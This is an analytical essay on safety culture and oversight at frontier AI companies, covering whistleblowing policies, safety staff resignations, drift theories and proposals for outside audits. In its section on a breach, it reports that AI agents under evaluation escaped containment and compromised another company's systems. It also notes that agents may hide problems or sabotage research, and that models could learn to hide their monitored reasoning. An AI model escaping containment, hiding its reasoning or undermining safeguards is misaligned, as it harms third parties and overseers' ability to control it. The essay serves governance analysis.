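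Z.ai has no framework, yet it reported holding a live emergency drill in the past year and testing whether it could withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. If this is true, its practice goes beyond its written procedures. The only evidence is the company's own report, but an outsider could easily check it by asking for the date of the drill and speaking to someone who took part.

Meta is the clearest case of a company whose conduct differs from its written policy. The institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 points, and Meta averaged 4.7 out of 10, not far behind Anthropic's 5.7, the highest average. At the same time, Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who had written a critical memoir, and she faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach. All nine companies scored zero for tracking how well their reporting systems work, for instance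 by counting cases of retaliation. The institute's description of good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A company could publish that figure without revealing any secrets.

The institute has its own position in these debates. It gives companies credit for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, and one of its reviewers heads Encode, the group whose lawyer disputed OpenAI's interpretation of its own framework in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex. These are reasons for caution about the grades, but they matter less for the companies' answers, which the institute published in full.

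### People who have left

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major launches, resigned and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes his complaint as being about culture, not a missing rule. He wrote that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, quotes him describing a company that works by trial and error. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are getting bigger as the systems get more capable.

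Robinson's account is valuable because he wrote the documents and could compare them with the work. He probably knew most about launches, and may have seen less of how staff trained models or used them internally. His judgement of the culture is also too general for an outsider to check in the way they could check a claim that staff skipped a particular test.

OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices, which does not address the point about trial and error. It had defended that approach, which it calls iterative deployment, in a 2025 post that described progress toward human-level AI as continuous rather than sudden (Fortune, 2025). The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether lessons from one model's small failures still apply to the next model. If abilities grow smoothly, developers can learn from frequent small failures without doing much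 harm. Learning this way does more harm when a single failure can hurt people outside the company, and the Hugging Face breach supports Robinson on that point.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson wants AI laboratories to run like nuclear plants. The American nuclear plants that Bourrier studied needed many staff to keep their procedures correct enough to follow to the letter. An AI company that demanded the same strict compliance without the staff to keep its procedures correct would give its researchers good reasons to work around them.

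Robinson's complaint has precedents. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, left in 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time (Fortune, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told the magazine that nearly half of the staff who had once worked on long-term risks had left. Similar complaints from people in different jobs over more than two years are stronger evidence than a single complaint. They are not independent, though, because Robinson was already at OpenAI when Leike left and must have known what he wrote.

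Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Coxon also warned that AI could cause human extinction. People who share this forecast can disagree about whether their colleagues work carefully today. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk.

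All this testimony is subject to selection bias, because people who leave angry are more likely to write essays than people who stay or leave contented. Nobody knows how many of Robinson's colleagues saw the same events and thought the company handled them well. Fear has the opposite effect, discouraging people with complaints from speaking. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public disclosures, though not reports to regulators. Bot Mutiny also notes reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation, and the dismissals may have been justified, but they could still make other people more cautious about speaking. Testimony is therefore more useful for deciding where to look than for estimating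 how common a problem is.

### The Hugging Face breach

Barkett and colleagues summarize OpenAI's report on the July breach, in which agents under evaluation escaped their containment environment and compromised another company's live systems. The breach happened during a safety check, since staff evaluate a model to learn what it can do before anyone relies on it. After a criticality experiment killed Louis Slotin, Los Alamos moved people a quarter of a mile away from such experiments.

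OpenAI's response also relied mostly on equipment. It temporarily halted some research runs and widened its monitoring. These repairs suggest that the main weakness was in containment and monitoring, but they don't show whether it came from a poor culture or an ordinary oversight. It would be most useful to know whether anyone at OpenAI had pointed out the gap in monitoring before July and, if so, how the company responded.

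OpenAI was investigating itself, as CDC did after its anthrax incident, and a company has reasons to prefer finding a fault it can fix over finding that its habits need to change. Outside commentators have blamed culture. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, argues that the leading laboratories don't seem to watch their models closely enough, and attributes this to frenetic competition and the culture of San Francisco. That is a reasonable guess, but it is based on the incident itself, not on observation of how staff work.

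Officials may not have pressed for more. *AI #179 Part 2*, a newsletter by thezvi, reproduces a reporter's notes of hallway conversations with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, during a visit to Congress. According to the notes, Altman said that OpenAI had permanently deactivated the rogue model, and when asked whether Hugging Face had come up, he answered "not really". Deactivating one model would not fix a gap in monitoring, which would also affect the next model.

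### Evidence that informal safeguards work

There is little published evidence that tacit norms make AI developers safer. This scarcity is a poor guide to whether the norms work, because a researcher who talks a colleague out of a risky experiment creates no public record. Most of the public cases come from the companies.

The best example concerns the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which staff can read for signs of misbehavior. Researchers have urged one another not to reward or penalize models for what they write there, because a model could learn to hide its reasoning and still misbehave. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally rewarded or penalized this reasoning, to a limited extent, in some models it had already released. It corrected the training and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. Staff noticed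 the breach of a research norm and the company reported it, although outsiders would have had great difficulty discovering it. However, the models had reached the public before anyone caught the mistake.

OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents may be another example of a developer doing more than it said its written rules required. The company maintained that its framework did not require protection against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex, but by the summer it was monitoring its internal agents for misalignment. Outside pressure may partly explain this, since OpenAI had faced a public accusation in February that it was doing too little.

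KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed a model release over safety concerns. The delay shows restraint, but it supports the case for tacit norms only if staff asked for it without a rule telling them to. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic judged its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws, too consequential to release without strong restrictions. Neither case shows whether colleagues, written thresholds or fear of governments had the most influence on the decision.

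Some written procedures could support informal norms. In February 2026 Anthropic gave staff a way to ask informally about possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Someone who is unsure whether a practice breaks the policy can ask about it without accusing a colleague. The policy also says that many employees will receive the company's risk reports without redactions, so people who know the work can compare the reports with what they see. The evidence that these procedures help would be stronger if Anthropic published how many inquiries it received and what changed as a result.

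In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. According to the reporter's notes, Altman called the petition "very important" and said that OpenAI had helped word it. The letter shows that many staff are willing to express concern together, but it is much weaker evidence that one engineer would interrupt a training run on a busy day. On American aircraft carriers, even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to stop flight operations. An AI developer could report how often junior staff had stopped a run or a launch, and whether their managers thanked them for it.

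### Whether companies can complete every process and still drift

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers could complete every safety process and still move toward disaster, because the forces behind the drift act through those processes. They name four mechanisms:

- production pressure, which gradually makes people who urge caution prove their case;
- false assurance from prior success, in which people treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety;
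- structural secrecy, in which the division of labour keeps warnings from people with the authority to act;
- erosion of independent oversight, in which overseers come to rely on the organizations they oversee.

The evidence for production pressure is fairly good. Robinson describes it from inside OpenAI, and Anthropic cited competitors when it dropped its promise to pause. In March 2025, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argued that the company's post on iterative deployment tipped it toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, Fortune reported. If he is right, the burden of proof had shifted as it did before the Challenger launch.

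Evidence of false assurance is harder to find. OpenAI responded to the July breach by tightening its controls and suspending work, whereas NASA's engineers redefined each new sign of damage as acceptable. One strict response doesn't rule out drift, because people may react strongly to a public embarrassment and still get used to smaller anomalies that outsiders never hear about.

On structural secrecy, Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who resigned publicly. But Leike said he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders for some time, so his concerns had reached the people with authority, who disagreed or gave them less weight. Better channels for information would not have helped. Barkett and colleagues also recommend requiring managers to answer safety objections in writing and pass them up a separate chain of command, which might help. This could still become a ritual in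 which staff file routine objections and receive routine replies.

The fourth mechanism fits well, because each company writes its own framework, runs the tests and decides whether it has complied. Barkett and colleagues compare this with the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. Boeing employees acting on behalf of the FAA did much of the safety analysis that the agency nominally oversaw. When some FAA engineers raised concerns, their managers overruled them. The comparison is weaker where a state requires independent audits, as Illinois will from 2028.

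Like Perrow's theory of normal accidents, the central claim is hard to disprove, because the absence of accidents is never evidence against it. No public case so far shows a company that completed all its procedures and failed anyway. OpenAI's monitoring had a gap before the Hugging Face breach, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerns a safeguard that critics say OpenAI skipped. To look for drift directly, an assessor could use a company's internal incident records to count how often staff lowered the severity rating of a type of anomaly and check what new evidence they had each time.

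Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reach a related conclusion from the study of industrial disasters. They argue that safety is a property of a whole system of people, equipment and incentives, and that accidents can happen when every part works as specified. Their example from AI is an American model that chose patients for extra care, using the cost of their past health care to measure how ill they were. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on others with the same illness, the model underestimated their needs, although its developers were explicitly concerned about bias.

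The health-care case supports the claim that careful people can follow a process and still cause harm. The flaw was there from the start, as it was in Dugway's approved method for killing anthrax, so this isn't an example of drift. Comparing today's practice with the original standard would reveal drift but not a flaw of this kind. Someone has to ask what the original standard left out, which is why Kroll and colleagues want organizations to value "curmudgeons", people who habitually criticize. They also say that workers in information technology will recognize cultures of permanent rush and "no bad news". Many probably would, but this appeal to readers' experience doesn't show how common such cultures are.

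### Where the comparisons are weak

Drift is movement away from a standard, and AI developers have few settled standards. Barkett and colleagues note that NASA drifted despite having mature procedures and that Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, whereas no leading AI laboratory is much more than a decade old. They think this makes AI developers' position worse, since whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. The lack of settled standards also makes drift harder to identify, because an outsider may not be able to tell whether a lax practice was once stricter or was the first thing anyone tried.

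Fast growth is another difference. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees" at OpenAI. Suppose that a company's headcount multiplies by k each year and that a share r of its staff stay each year. The share of current staff who have been there for at least T years is then

(r/k)ᵀ.

In a hypothetical company that doubles its headcount every year and keeps 90% of its existing staff, only about 6% of employees would have been there for at least three and a half years. With the same departure rate and no growth, about 69% would have. Rapid hiring can therefore leave a company with few people to teach its norms even if hardly anyone leaves. Aircraft carriers coped with high turnover because many newcomers had served on similar ships. AI developers could gain the same advantage by hiring from one another, provided those hires brought good habits.

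Secrecy also limits the comparison with university biology. Eastern University's coordinators could walk into other laboratories and ask questions, and the EPA could send inspectors. Barkett and colleagues point out that the expertise needed to judge the most advanced AI systems builds up inside the companies that make them, and that the gap between insiders and outsiders widens every year. A regulator who visited an AI developer might therefore not recognize warning signs.

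Finally, AI agents now do some of the work. Tacit norms protected Med Laboratory because its members needed one another's trust and help. Nobody has shown that an agent cares about its standing with colleagues, so its developers have to rely on training, limits on access and monitoring. Unlike a damaged O-ring, an agent may also conceal a problem or work against the safeguards, and in its survey answer OpenAI discusses models that might sabotage research. OpenAI uses another AI model as the monitor, which is a weaker check than a sceptical colleague if it shares the agent's blind spots.

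### Ways to check from outside

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information should verify companies' safety claims. Its lead writer is Brundage, who now works at an organization called AVERI, and several of his co-authors work for groups that already test AI models and could gain business from audits. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

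| Level | What auditors can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and a proposed baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
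| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and cover the full range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors would examine records of decisions, computing use and internal deployment, and would interview staff. AAL-2 is probably the lowest level that would reveal much about unwritten practice. An auditor at AAL-1 would depend on answers like the one OpenAI gave about its monitoring, and could easily miss the same gap.

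Outside testers currently work under tighter limits than these. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers need its approval to publish results from before a launch, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the final say over what appears in their own reports. METR, which evaluates AI models, did publish independently and wrote that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions. Among its outside testers, OpenAI listed only METR and the British and American government institutes as having no financial ties to the company.

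Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits could become a formality, and that a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. They propose that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, and that auditors periodically review things that change more slowly, such as safety culture. To protect auditors' independence, they would require auditors to disclose financial ties, prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and AI companies.

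Kroll and colleagues include model-focused auditing and documentation among "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", activities that nobody has shown to make a system safer. This criticism applies only partly to audits of a whole organization, because they cover people and incentives. Still, the record of audits in refineries and fuel depots justifies the worry, and the first AI audits should include a test of whether their findings predict outcomes such as later incidents.

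Researchers also disagree about how much auditors should publish. Under Brundage and colleagues' plan, boards and sometimes regulators would read the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. Barkett and colleagues prefer a body that publishes its assessments and does not depend on the company for money or cooperation. They model it on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to open their records, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge the auditors. A reasonable compromise would be to keep routine audits partly confidential and publish investigations of serious incidents in full.

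Evaluators placed inside a company could learn things that a periodic audit would miss, such as what a team does when it gets a worrying result the day before a launch. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legal requirements that include placing evaluators inside laboratories. METR has begun a pilot with OpenAI that goes partway toward this, with regular assessments of AI research and loss-of-control risks instead of a single test before each release.

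The main danger is that evaluators come to see things as their hosts do. The Boeing employees who checked Boeing's work for the FAA are the extreme case, and Perrow criticized the researchers on the aircraft carriers for getting too close to the crews. A government could reduce the danger by paying the evaluators, rotating them between companies and letting them report outside the company without its approval. Companies will object that every extra person with access could leak secrets or model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They have a point, and evaluators may have to read some material only on site. Skilled evaluators are also scarce, so one who spends a year inside a single company is unavailable to the others.

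Confidential interviews are cheaper. Their value depends on whom the interviewers choose and whether those people feel safe to talk. Suppose that a share q of staff know about a warning that managers ignored, and that a share t of those people would tell an interviewer. If the interviewer picks n people at random from a large company, the chance that none of them mentions it is

(1 − qt)ⁿ.

If 10% of staff know about a warning (q) and 60% of those who know would tell an auditor (t), both invented figures, the auditor needs 49 interviews for a 95% chance of hearing about it. If fear lowers t to 20%, the auditor needs 149. If the auditor interviews only people who worked on one particular launch, and half of them know about the warning, nine interviews are enough when t is 60%.

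With only nine people, managers can often guess who spoke. The auditor can make this harder by interviewing everyone on the team, including people with nothing to report, and by leaving out details that only one person would know. Companies may object that unhappy employees will exaggerate, so the auditor should treat an allegation as a lead and look for the message, test result or computing log that would confirm it.
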